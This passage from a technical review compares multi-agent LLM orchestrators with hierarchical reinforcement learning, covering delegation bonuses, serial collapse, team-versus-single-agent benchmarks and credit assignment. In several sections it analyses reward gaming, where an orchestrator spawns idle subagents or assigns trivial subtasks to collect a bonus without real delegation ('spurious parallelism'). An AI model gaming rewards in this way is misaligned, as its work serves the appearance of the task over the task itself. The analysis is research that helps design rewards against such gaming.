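Suppose that early in training the orchestrator succeeds 60 percent of the time alone and 50 percent of the time with subagents. Without a bonus, it learns to work alone. If success earns a reward of 1, a bonus of 0.15 for creating subagents raises the expected reward for delegating to 0.65, compared with 0.60 for working alone, so the orchestrator keeps practicing delegation. If practice raises its success rate with subagents to 75 percent, delegating is better even without the bonus.

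The same bonus would do harm if it were permanent. Some tasks do not divide well, and delegation might succeed on them only 55 percent of the time even after practice. With the bonus, delegation would still score 0.70, against 0.60 for working alone. Phasing out the bonus lets the orchestrator learn when not to delegate. Working alone is the right choice on many tasks, and it counts as collapse only if delegation would have done better. Developers can check this by requiring the orchestrator to delegate and comparing the results.

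An orchestrator can also keep delegating but always in the same way. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trains a small model to coordinate agents and tools, and rewards it for varying the sequences it uses. Without this reward, variety fell quickly and never recovered, and accuracy leveled off at a lower value. The researchers conclude that the model had committed early to a single dominant path. This is very close to one option taking over, and the variety reward resembles the bonus for varied choices that Henaff and colleagues used in training. An efficiency reward also discouraged the model from making pointless extra calls to earn the variety reward.

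### Subagents created for the bonus

A reward for creating subagents lets the orchestrator collect a bonus without delegating any real work. In the example above, it could do the whole task itself and also create a few subagents with nothing useful to do. It would then succeed 60 percent of the time and still collect the bonus, for a total reward of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for real delegation. *Kimi K2.5* calls this spurious parallelism.

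The term r_finish is meant to prevent it. If completed subtasks add another 0.15, real delegation earns a reward of 0.80, while idle subagents still earn 0.75. This works only if the idle subagents have nothing to complete, and an orchestrator could give them trivial subtasks, much as a manager penalized for every missed subgoal learns to set subgoals that are very close. Phasing out λ₂ also removes the incentive for trivial subtasks.

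Kimi's training also limits time in a way that makes idle subagents useless. It counts critical steps, the number of steps on the longest chain of work:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,ₜ + maxᵢ S_sub,ᵢ,ₜ)

The critical steps in each stage t are the orchestrator's S_main steps (usually one) plus the steps of the slowest subagent. Suppose a task needs 40 searches. If four subagents do ten each, the total is 11 critical steps. If one does 34 and the others do two each, the total is 35. If the orchestrator does all 40 itself, creating idle subagents cannot bring the total below 40. With a limit of 20 critical steps, the team can finish only if it splits the searches fairly evenly among the subagents.

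The training tasks also encourage delegation, although the prompts never tell the orchestrator to delegate. Many tasks require searching many sources or following several lines of reasoning, and a single agent would struggle to finish them within its step limit. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose gradually during training. This fits the explanation, but comparing these results with training that lacked the bonus would test it better.

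Simple measures of parallel work do not distinguish useful subagents from idle ones. *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for orchestrators, defines a parallelism rate as the average number of subagents running at once, and warns that a high rate does not mean the parallel work is effective. Its second measure, parallelism gain, is the total time of all model and tool calls divided by the time the whole task took. If four subagents each work for ten minutes at the same time, the gain is about four, even if they all run the same searches, because the measure counts duplicated work as time saved. To detect the duplication, one would have to compare the team's finishing time with a single agent's on the same task.

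### A jointly trained team that kept its members

Training every agent on one shared reward does not always lead to collapse. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to act as a chief executive and up to eight specialists. As in ReMA, all the agents shared the same weights and received the same credit for the result, but there were two important differences.

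The first was a penalty for hiring too few specialists, proportional to the number of unfilled places. The second was a deadline. As Zarov and colleagues explain, if one agent earns the same return as a team, a reward that ignores time doesn't favor the team for being faster. They therefore stopped each run after a fixed time, two hours at first and just over five by the end of training, and counted only the reward earned by then. On a task too long for one agent to finish in that time, extra agents could increase the return.

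The hiring penalty has the same loophole as Kimi's bonus, since the chief executive could hire specialists and leave them idle. That does not seem to have happened on a large scale. Later in training, doubling the number of specialists increased the amount of code by about a third. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but idle specialists would not have written any. The share of teams in which one member reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 percent.

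The work still became more concentrated. In tasks to build software from scratch, the share of opening plans that divided the code between agents fell from 71 to 36 percent. Plans in which one agent wrote the code and others tested and reviewed it rose from 22 to 49 percent. When a team had a lead engineer, that engineer made twice as many calls to tools that produced work as the other specialists did.

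This may simply be a good way to write software, since several people changing the same code often get in each other's way, although it also looks like the beginning of a takeover. What matters most is whether the testers and reviewers influence the final program, which the attention-blocking test could help determine. If blocking a reviewer's message hardly changed what the lead engineer did next, the reviewer would be no more useful than ReMA's silent reasoner.

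### Why MAST has no mode for collapse

None of MAST's 14 failure modes describes a team that has turned into a single agent, mainly because the agents in the teams it studied were never trained together. A reasoner in such a team may contribute little, but it cannot learn from the team's results to contribute less.

The frameworks also made this failure unlikely. ChatDev and MetaGPT have fixed roles, so every agent gets a turn whether or not the others need it. The annotators were looking for errors in single runs, and a brief reply that agrees with the planner does not look like an error. They would probably have labeled the "ELLIPSE" run as incomplete verification, because nobody checked the letter count. The collapse is visible only when comparing the reasoner's influence at different points in training.

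Agents that were not trained together can also fail to delegate. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a supervisor reorganized a team of coding agents that was trying to speed up a program for graphics processors. In one version, an agent could create a helper but never did. The supervisor then assigned two agents itself, one to fix a stubborn bug and the other to make smaller improvements. The program's speed rose from 0.34 to 0.49 times that of an expert-written version. The agent working on the bug failed, so the gain came from letting the other agent continue without waiting.

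This is only one case, but it shows that an agent can ignore an opportunity to delegate even without joint training. The cause must have differed from that of serial collapse, because no reward from the team's work had changed the agent's weights. The cause may have been habits learned while working alone, or the wording of the offer. The case is therefore only a partial counterpart of one option taking over.

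### How close the match with HRL is

Serial collapse is the closest match so far between failures in the two fields. Like an option's takeover, it arises when the upper level decides which agent or option does the next piece of work. The causes are also largely the same, since a single policy can earn the task reward and early training favors whichever way of working already does best. Developers in both fields have responded by rewarding the upper level for using its other choices.

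The parallel with idle subagents is more speculative. A manager given a bonus for varying its choices could collect it by switching between options that all behave identically, which would be the same kind of cheating. Rewarding each option separately, as Henaff and colleagues mostly did, would make this harder.

The lazy reasoner is a harder case. Option-critic's update does not divide by the number of turns or anything equivalent. If the theorem explained the whole failure, laziness would be only a partial counterpart of a takeover, and an HRL researcher would have no remedy for it. Unequal practice does not explain it either, because ReMA's planner and reasoner share their weights, so training one also changes the other.

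But the theorem does not show that training favors short runs overall, and the researchers report that removing the division reduces laziness without eliminating it. Like an option's takeover, the remaining laziness probably occurs because the reward depends on the answer, which one agent can produce alone. One could test how much laziness remains by training ReMA with only the division removed and measuring the reasoner's influence throughout. If that influence still fell to almost zero, the lazy reasoner would be a full counterpart to the option's takeover after all.

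## Teams that do no better than a single agent

A team can keep all its members busy and still achieve no more than a single agent would. Detecting this failure requires running a single agent on the same tasks, because the trace of one team run doesn't show it. The result of that comparison depends on how much time, text and data the single agent gets. HRL researchers faced the same problem several years earlier.

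### What hierarchy added for the simulated ant

HIRO and similar systems solved ant tasks on which non-hierarchical, or "flat", agents made almost no progress. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tried to find out why. A manager's decisions last many steps and concern places rather than joint movements. Either feature could help the system learn from its experience or collect better experience, which gives four hypotheses.

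| | Learning | Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions last many steps | Information about a reward travels back over fewer decisions | A random choice persists, so the ant gets farther |
| Decisions concern places | The value of a place is easier to learn than the value of a joint movement | Random variation changes where the ant goes, not just how a leg twitches |

A random walk illustrates the top right cell. Someone who takes 100 steps, choosing a random direction for each, typically ends up about 10 steps from the start. If they choose a new direction only every ten steps, they typically end up about 32 steps away.

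The four test tasks were a U-shaped maze, a route blocked by a movable obstacle, and two tasks in which the ant had to push a small block to a target. HIRO's manager sets a new subgoal every ten steps. This interval affects both learning and exploration, so the researchers varied it separately for each. Any interval longer than one step was enough for learning. Longer intervals for exploration helped on three of the tasks, but HIRO often made some progress even with a new subgoal at every step. The length of the manager's decisions therefore did not explain the whole advantage.

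They then trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO and drew 30 percent of its training data from HIRO's experience. If hierarchy made learning itself easier, the shadow agent should have fallen behind. It roughly matched HIRO on three tasks and did slightly worse in the maze, as long as it learned from the sum of several rewards at a time rather than from one. A flat agent that also learned from several rewards at a time but had none of HIRO's data made almost no progress, so the shadow agent's success depended on that data.

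Finally, the researchers let flat agents, which have no manager, collect good data themselves. Their Explore & Exploit method switches at random every few steps between a policy trained on the task reward and one trained to reach randomly chosen places. Switching Ensemble switches in the same way among five policies, all trained on the task reward. Explore & Exploit matched HRL on every task except the harder of the two block-pushing tasks, and Switching Ensemble matched it on every task except the blocked route, so at least one of them matched HRL on each task.

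These methods still borrow a good deal from HRL. Both use several policies, and both did worse when the policies shared one network. Explore & Exploit also keeps a goal-reaching policy much like HIRO's worker. The experiments therefore show only that a manager's learned choice of subgoals added little on these tasks, not that hierarchy is useless.

### Later tests of the exploration account

Some later results fit this account. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Complex 3D Environments* (2023) compared a hierarchical agent with a strong flat one on eight tasks that demand a lot of exploration. The two performed about equally well, with the hierarchical agent slightly ahead more often than not. In *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (2023), the hierarchical agent learned hard tasks that a flat agent with the same data could not. But its manager still learned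 by trial and error, and it could explore by trying out written instructions, which the flat agent could not do.

Exploration cannot explain the gains from hierarchy in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and never acts during training. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found that offline learning scales better with a shorter horizon, the number of steps over which the system must estimate values or plan actions. A hierarchy can shorten the horizon for both tasks. A flat agent can shorten it for value estimates by learning from several rewards at a time, as the shadow agent did, but it still has to choose every action separately.

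The amount of training may matter too. The ant agents trained for 10 million steps, whereas Henaff and colleagues trained agents for 30 billion steps on NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game. Their hierarchical agents clearly beat the flat ones. Most of their experiments used separate rewards for the options, which require prior knowledge of the game, and part of the lead may come from these rewards rather than from the hierarchy.

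The ant experiments also did not measure transfer, the reuse of skills on new tasks. Klissarov and colleagues point out that discovering a useful hierarchy takes computation and often extra experience, which the agent has to make up for by using the hierarchy afterwards. Tests on one task at a time are therefore hard for HRL.

### Teams and single agents on similar budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made a similar comparison for language models, running nine of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the software joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralized team has an orchestrator, a decentralized team debates as equals, and a hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets subagents write to each other. Single agents and teams had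 the same tools and prompts, and the members of a team shared roughly as many steps as a single agent had.

The table gives the average success rates.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralized team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (centralized) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% (decentralized) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (decentralized) |
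| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

Only the first and last rows show a large effect. Teams did 57 to 81 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis and 39 to 70 percent worse on PlanCraft. Across all benchmarks and team types, the average change was −0.3 percent. The small differences on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench mean little, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks there.

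The traces suggest why the two extremes differ. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the material into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one subagent to the recipe, a second to the inventory, which everyone could already see, and a third to the crafting. Only the crafting was necessary, and the other two jobs used up steps. In financial analysis, one subagent could read the news, another company filings, and a third could look at operations, all without waiting for one another. A single agent went through these sources one at a time and covered less.

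The token budgets were less equal than the study's design suggests. Kim and colleagues report that all systems used the same number of reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), about 4,800 per attempt. They also report that centralized teams had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens as single agents, despite almost the same overall success rate. Both can be true only if the teams used about three times as many tokens in total, perhaps by reading each other's messages. This strengthens the evidence that teams did worse on PlanCraft, but weakens the evidence that they did better on financial analysis, since the extra tokens may explain some of the gain.

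According to the study, extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of tasks. The evidence for that threshold is weak. The threshold is the ratio of two regression coefficients, and one of them, the effect of adding agents, is 0.040 with a confidence interval that includes zero (−0.074 to 0.155). On WorkBench, a single agent succeeded 63 percent of the time, but a decentralized team still did slightly better. Whether the work divides into independent parts seems to predict whether a team will help better than the single agent's score does.

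### How errors grow

In the study, independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 compared with a single agent, decentralized teams by 7.8, hybrid teams by 5.1 and centralized teams by 4.4. Kim and colleagues attribute the ranking to verification, since an orchestrator can check its subagents' results before combining them, while nobody checks an independent team's output.

These figures, including the factor of 17 for independent teams, measure not wrong answers but extra work in the traces that the researchers attribute to failures of coordination. Single agents succeeded 46.6 percent of the time and independent teams 37.0 percent, so the independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often (63.0/53.4). Centralized teams succeeded 46.3 percent of the time, so they failed almost exactly as often as single agents. In the study's regression, the trace measure also did not significantly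 predict success once the regression controlled for other features of the team.

In 16 to 25 percent of cases, single agents left out information they had already established. Centralized teams did so in 8 percent of cases and independent teams in 24 percent, which is consistent with an orchestrator catching omissions. But hybrid teams, which also have an orchestrator, had coordination failures such as misread messages in 12.4 percent of cases, compared with 1.8 percent for centralized teams. The extra channels between subagents apparently caused more of these failures than the orchestrator could catch.

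### More agents or more attempts

A team makes many model calls, so part of its advantage over a single agent may come from having more attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies to separate that part from the rest. One of them, by Choi and colleagues, compared a single answer, a debate among five agents, and a majority vote over the five answers the agents gave before debating. On average over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time, the debate 71.5 percent and the vote 74.7 percent. The debate appears helpful when compared with a single answer, but it was less accurate than the vote, which used fewer tokens.

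The same pattern appears in the other studies. Teams beat a single answer in 123 of the comparisons that also included a vote or a similar method, but in 53 of those they did no better than the vote or similar method. Six of the nine studies were designed to test claims about teams sceptically, so these numbers do not measure how often teams help in general. The nine also include the work of Kim and colleagues, so the audit is only partly independent evidence.

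Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, fixed the number of thinking tokens, which make up the text a model writes for itself before it answers. They tested four models on questions that require several linked facts. The table shows the average accuracy for a single agent and for three of the five team designs. The sequential team splits the question into steps and passes notes from one agent to the next. In the ensemble, a judge picks one of several independent answers.

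| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, the models could hardly reason, so the first row is not very informative. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent was ahead. At 10,000 tokens, debate and the ensemble had nearly caught up, but the sequential team had not. These token counts were upper limits, and the single agent usually used less of its allowance than the teams did, so the comparison, if anything, favored the teams.

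Tran and Kiela explain the result with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that a team derives from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Notes on a document cannot reveal more about the answer than the document itself does. An ideal reader of C would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of M.

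The theorem does not cover a team whose members bring in something that C lacks. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists three cases where communication can help: the agents hold different evidence, an outside check such as a test suite can reject wrong answers, or the agents run on different models that make different mistakes. But having different evidence does not guarantee that a team will do well. In one of his experiments, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model, had to choose among four candidates, and each copy saw only part of the evidence. After debating, they chose correctly 18 percent of the time, worse than guessing. One copy with all the evidence was right 92.5 percent of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

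### More subagents, but not always more speed

A team whose answers are no better than a single agent's might still produce them faster. *SwarmBench* tested this on 400 tasks with ten newer models as orchestrators, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number of subagents.

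Spending more did not reliably improve accuracy. On five of the eight tasks, some cheap configurations came close to the best result. The orchestrators were weakest at combining their subagents' results, a step that a single agent does not need.

The benchmark's single agents averaged 18 to 24 percent, while teams led by GPT-5.4 averaged 50 percent. But these single agents were the smaller models available as subagents, and they did not get an equal budget. The comparison is somewhat fairer for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was tested both alone and as an orchestrator. It averaged 24 percent alone and 33 percent as an orchestrator, but on a file-downloading task it scored 40 percent alone and 34 percent as an orchestrator.

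Part of the teams' lead probably came from extra attempts by several models. On a task requiring wide web searches, GPT-5-mini scored 6 alone, a vote among the subagent models scored 27, and a team led by GPT-5.4 scored 39. Voting thus achieved more than half of the team's gain over GPT-5-mini without an orchestrator. On diagnosing faults in computer systems, however, the vote scored 0 and the team scored 10, so extra attempts could not replace dividing the work on that task.

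Adding agents also increases the total number of tokens a team uses. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, but the total kept rising beyond that point. Tokens per agent does not measure the quality of the applications.

### Tasks that exceed one context

The case for a team is strongest when a task does not fit in one agent's context. Tran and Kiela's theorem assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything in its context, which real models do not. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30 percent of the words in the context with random ones, the single agent still did better than the sequential team, but at 70 percent the team was clearly ahead. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead. The team seems to have helped most when the text was badly corrupted,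 rather than just longer.

Research on the web can produce far more text than any context holds. *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave an orchestrator a context of 128,000 tokens and each subagent a context of 64,000. If ten subagents each read 60,000 tokens and send back a report of 2,000, the orchestrator can use the findings from 600,000 tokens of reading while adding only 20,000 to its own context. The orchestrator also has to tell each subagent why its subtask matters and what the team has already found, since a subagent given only an instruction tends to repeat earlier searches.

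After training on successful runs of this kind, a model with 30 billion parameters scored 68.1 percent on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions. Before that training, it had scored 43.4 percent without any method for managing its context. The gain of almost 25 points combines the effects of training, delegation and extra reading. MiroThinker-1.7-mini, a model of the same size whose developers have used fixed rules to trim the context, scored 67.9 percent. Delegation may therefore be one of several good ways to work within a limited context. Lan and colleagues regard their system as a single agent that manages its context, since the orchestrator and subagents are the same model.

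The comparisons at equal budgets hardly test this advantage. The single agents in the study by Kim and colleagues took about seven turns on average, so most of them probably never came close to filling their context. The results are therefore a much more reliable guide to short tasks than to research that lasts for hours.

### Whether the cause is the same

When a hierarchy adds nothing, the reason is largely the same in both fields. In principle, a single policy is enough in hierarchical reinforcement learning, as it is when one option takes over, and a single language-model agent is enough if it has all the evidence in its context. Dividing the work can only make a good result easier to reach, and a single agent with the same help can often do as well.

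Exploration in HRL produces data from which the policy learns, so the benefit lasts after the exploring has stopped. A prompted team learns nothing from its extra attempts, so its wider search helps only if the right answer is picked out before the run ends. On one set of 1,175 questions, Tran and Kiela's sequential team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. The team got 72 questions right that the single agent got wrong, but it lost 124 that the single agent got right, often because it had drifted away from the question. Parallel work and separate contexts have no close equivalent in HIRO, where a single ant acts one step at a time and the manager sees the whole state.

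Orchestrators trained with reinforcement learning are closer to HRL, because what they try during training changes what they do later. The shadow experiment would also work for them. Researchers could train a single agent partly on a team's successful runs, then test the agent and the team on tasks that fit into one context. If the single agent matched the team, the team's main contribution would have been its training data, as was the case for HIRO on the ant tasks.

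## Unstable training between levels, and tracing a result to one agent

An orchestrator that learns from its own runs can draw the wrong lesson for two reasons, both of which also apply to managers in HRL. Its subagents may have changed since a run, so the same instruction might now produce a different result. Even if nothing has changed, it may be unclear which decision caused the run's result.

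### Records that go out of date

Suppose a manager tells a simulated ant to go 5 metres ahead. The worker is still clumsy and covers only 2 metres before the manager's next decision. The manager stores the subgoal, the result and the reward. After more training the worker walks well, and the same subgoal takes the ant the full 5 metres, so the record is now wrong. If the ant needs to turn after 2 metres to get through a maze, a manager that follows the record will still ask for 5, and the ant will walk past the turning.

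Non-stationarity harms a manager in this way when the manager learns from stored experience. Learning only from fresh runs limits the harm but requires many more runs. HIRO reuses old experience, which helped it learn its maze tasks from a few million steps, so it needs a way to correct the stored records.

Its remedy is to replace the old subgoal with one that would make today's worker do what the earlier worker did. Nachum and colleagues score each candidate subgoal g̃ by how likely the current worker would be to repeat the recorded actions:

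log p(a | g̃) = −½ Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖² + constant

The sum runs over the steps between two of the manager's decisions. At step i, aᵢ is the recorded action, sᵢ is the state, and μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ) is the action the current worker would choose. The subgoal is a desired change in position, so g̃ᵢ shrinks as the ant approaches the target.

For example, a much simpler worker might choose only a stride length and have once taken ten strides of 0.2 metres. If the current worker would take strides of 0.5 metres when asked for 5 metres, the squared differences add up to 10 × 0.3² = 0.9, and that subgoal scores half of this with a minus sign, or −0.45. If it would take strides of 0.3 metres when asked for 3, that subgoal scores −0.05. If it would take strides of 0.2 metres when asked for 2, that subgoal scores 0, the highest of the three, and is chosen. The corrected record then pairs a subgoal of 2 metres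 with a result of 2 metres, which matches what the current worker would do.

HIRO compares only ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change in position the ant actually achieved, and eight random subgoals near that change. Sometimes none fits well. If the early worker stumbled sideways, there may be no subgoal that would make a competent worker stumble the same way, so even the best label will be inaccurate.

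### What the correction achieved

Nachum and colleagues trained HIRO with and without the correction, ten times each. The uncorrected version often did quite well. The correction clearly helped on the two harder tasks, in which the ant has to push a block out of its way or push one into a chasm and walk across. Non-stationarity was therefore a problem, but it did not always stop the system from learning.

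Nachum and colleagues also tried removing the cause of outdated records by training the worker alone for two million steps on random subgoals, freezing it, and then training only the manager. This did worse than full HIRO on the harder navigation tasks, probably because those tasks need different movements at different stages and the frozen worker could no longer learn them. It did better on a simpler task, gathering apples while avoiding bombs, which they take as a sign that their correction is imperfect. But freezing the worker also stopped its random exploratory movements, which also made its results more predictable, so the gain may not be due only to the absence of outdated records.

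### Replacing the subgoal with the state reached

HAC, the system of Levy and colleagues, always replaces a missed subgoal with the state that the worker reached. In the example, both systems would change 5 metres to 2, but they could differ if today's worker still covered only 2 metres when asked for 5. HIRO would then probably keep the original subgoal, because it best explains the old actions, and the record would still show a miss. HAC would record a successful request for 2 metres.

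HAC's records do not go out of date as the worker improves, because they describe a worker that always reaches its subgoal. The main criticism is that this hides the worker's limits, since a missed subgoal is replaced with the state the worker did reach and recorded as a success, so HAC also needs subgoal testing. HIRO's records can show these limits without a separate test, but they must be corrected again whenever the worker changes.

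### Teams whose models change

This problem does not arise within a run if the agents' weights are fixed. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same instruction can produce different answers, but the probabilities of those answers stay the same for the same context.

A similar mismatch can arise when a developer replaces a subagent's model. The developer may have written in the orchestrator's prompt that the coding agent can edit only one file at a time, or training may have taught the orchestrator to give that agent small tasks. If a better model takes over, the orchestrator will keep dividing work that no longer needs dividing. If a cheaper, less capable model takes over, the orchestrator may assign it tasks that are too large. This partly resembles the problem HIRO addresses, since the orchestrator's information is out of date, but the change happens all at once.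 A developer can fix an outdated prompt by editing it, but a trained habit is harder to correct.

There seems to be little direct evidence on how much such replacements matter. According to Zhang's survey, researchers have also hardly studied how well an orchestrator's behavior carries over when developers train it with one number of subagents and deploy it with another. Moonshot, for example, reports up to 300 subagents for Kimi K2.6, three times as many as for its predecessor, K2.5.

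### One average for several agents

When the orchestrator and its subagents learn together, each again has to adapt to partners that keep changing. Many of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which, like ReMA's training, compares each run's reward with the average for a group of runs on the same question. GRPO normally uses fresh runs from the current models, so it has fewer outdated records than HIRO. But teams trained this way can still be unstable for a different reason.

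Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, trace much of the instability to the use of one average for all agents. Ordinary GRPO gives every agent in a run the same advantage,

A = (R − μ) / σ,

where R is the run's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. However, some agents act in only some of the runs, and those runs may have very different rewards. For an agent k, the expected squared size of an update grows roughly in proportion to

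(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²,

where μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation over the steps at which agent k acts.

Suppose a team answers a question correctly in 18 of 20 runs. It calls a search agent once in each of four runs, and two of those four are correct. Then μ is 0.9 and σ is 0.3, while μₖ and σₖ are both 0.5 for the search agent. The ratio is (0.25 + 0.16)/0.09, or about 4.6. The search agent gets an advantage of −3 in a wrong run and +0.33 in a correct one. The excess makes individual updates larger and noisier, and one very large update can undo a lot of learning. On average it does not push the search agent in a particular direction, because the model's alternatives rise and fall together and the effects cancel.

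*Dr. MAS* uses each agent's own mean and standard deviation instead. In the example, the search agent's advantages become +1 and −1. Feng and colleagues tested this on a team in which a verifier decides whether there is enough evidence, calls a search agent if there is not, and finally calls an agent to write the answer. The table gives the average accuracy on seven sets of questions.

| Model size and weights | Single agent, GRPO | Team, GRPO | Team, *Dr. MAS* |
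|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, shared | 32.5% | 34.8% | 36.7% |
| 3 billion, separate | 32.5% | 34.5% | 36.9% |
| 7 billion, shared | 42.1% | 41.5% | 42.5% |
| 7 billion, separate | 42.1% | 28.0% | 43.8% |

In the last row, the team trained with ordinary GRPO collapsed and learned never to call its search agent. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the very large updates. This case accounts for most of the headline gain on search tasks, a relative increase of 15.2 percent, or about 5.3 percentage points. Without the last row, the average gain is about 1.8 points. On math problems, where no collapse occurred, the average gain was about 3.2 points.

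Further tests make it less likely that the collapse was just an unlucky training run. Using each agent's own mean with the group's standard deviation raised accuracy from 28.0 to 39.1 percent, and using the group's mean with each agent's own standard deviation raised it to 42.9 percent. The larger effect of the standard deviation suggests that the agents' rewards differed more in spread than in average.

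This instability only partly matches HIRO's non-stationarity. Both disrupt learning between levels, but in the 20-run example no agent had changed and no record was out of date, so relabelling old instructions would not have helped. HIRO avoids the shared-average problem because its manager and worker have separate rewards and separate estimates of future reward.

### Separate rewards, or frozen subagents

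Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, separate the levels more completely. Their method, M-GRPO, trains an orchestrator and a subagent as two models on separate servers, and compares each one's rewards only with rewards at the same level. The orchestrator's reward depends mostly on whether the final answer is correct. The subagent's reward is

0.1 · format + 0.4 · correct final answer + 0.5 · quality of the subtask,

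and another language model judges the quality. An answer in an invalid format earns nothing. According to Hong and colleagues, too much weight on the final answer would punish a subagent for the orchestrator's mistakes, and too much weight on the subtask would reward work that does not help the team. FeUdal Networks has the same trade-off in its constant α. There, however, a formula measures whether the worker followed the subgoal, while M-GRPO relies on a judge that can be wrong.

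A run may call the subagent once or many times, which makes it difficult to train in equal batches. M-GRPO therefore keeps eight subagent records per run, copying or dropping records at random to reach that number. As a result, a subagent's only call in one run counts as much as eight calls in another.

Training both models worked better than training only the orchestrator on all three sets of research questions that Hong and colleagues tested. This resembles HIRO's results on the harder tasks, where a frozen worker also limited the whole system. But the comparison does not show that separate averages caused the gain, because it did not include two learning models that shared one average. A single agent did worst in the training curves, but it used 32 GPUs, while the jointly trained team used 64.

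An earlier version of M-GRPO learned partly from runs by older versions of the models and did not align the two agents' records. The version that aligned them, and kept the data closer to the current models, earned higher rewards. This is the closest evidence that the problem of outdated data, which HIRO addresses, also occurs in agent teams. But the two versions differed in both respects, so the higher rewards may have come mainly from the alignment.

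Many developers avoid the problem by freezing the subagents and training only the orchestrator, which Zhang describes as the cheapest and most common approach. As with HIRO's frozen worker, the frozen subagents cannot learn skills that the new tasks require. This probably matters less for a language model, which starts with general skills, than for a simulated ant that has only practised walking to random places.

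### What a subagent was worth

Freezing the subagents does not tell the orchestrator which of its decisions helped. This is the problem of credit assignment, and it is especially difficult for the decision to create, or "spawn", a subagent. The value of spawning at some point in a run is

E[R | h, spawn] − E[R | h, no spawn],

where h is everything that has happened so far and R is the final reward. If an orchestrator spawned a subagent in all of 100 runs and succeeded in 80, the first term is about 80 percent. The second could be 30 percent or 85, since there are no runs from which to estimate it.

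Comparing runs with and without subagents can still mislead, because an orchestrator may spawn subagents mainly for hard tasks. In a hypothetical example, it spawns them for 80 of 100 hard tasks and 20 of 100 easy ones.

| | Success with a subagent | Success without one |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 50% of 80 | 30% of 20 |
| Easy tasks | 95% of 20 | 90% of 80 |
| All tasks | 59% | 78% |

Spawning subagents helps with both kinds of task, yet it seems to lower the overall success rate by 19 points. Measuring the value of spawning requires comparing runs that were the same up to the decision whether to spawn.

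GRPO provides some of these comparisons because all the runs in a group start from the same question. If the first decision is whether to spawn a subagent, and the orchestrator sometimes does and sometimes doesn't, the group's rewards are evidence of which choice works better. But this evidence disappears as the orchestrator favors one choice more strongly. If it spawns a subagent 95 percent of the time, then in about 66 percent of groups of eight, every run will have one. Later decisions are harder to compare because the runs have already diverged.

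None of the methods in Zhang's survey for learning when to spawn subagents estimates what would have happened if the orchestrator had chosen differently. Kimi K2.5's reward for creating subagents encourages the orchestrator to try them but does not measure what each one contributed. Zhang also found no method that credits a decision not to spawn. Such a decision produces no subagent work to evaluate.

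Some methods divide credit among agents or messages already in a run. C3 replaces a message with alternatives and estimates how the result would change. SHARP uses the Shapley value, an agent's average contribution over all the groups it could join. Three agents can form only eight groups, counting the empty one, but 20 can form over a million, so SHARP estimates the average from a sample. The Shapley value also assumes a fixed set of agents, whereas an orchestrator that spawns subagents decides which agents exist.

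The spawning problem has an equivalent in HRL, where a manager that always picks the same option gets no direct evidence about the others. But an HRL manager often returns to the same or similar states, so occasional random choices gradually provide that evidence. An orchestrator's state is much less likely to recur because it includes the whole text of the run so far.

### Finding the step at fault

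A developer with a failed run also wants to know which agent made the mistake and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset for testing whether language models can identify both. The dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 teams. An algorithm designed 126 of the teams, each for one question, and their runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a team designed by people, and can exceed 100 steps.

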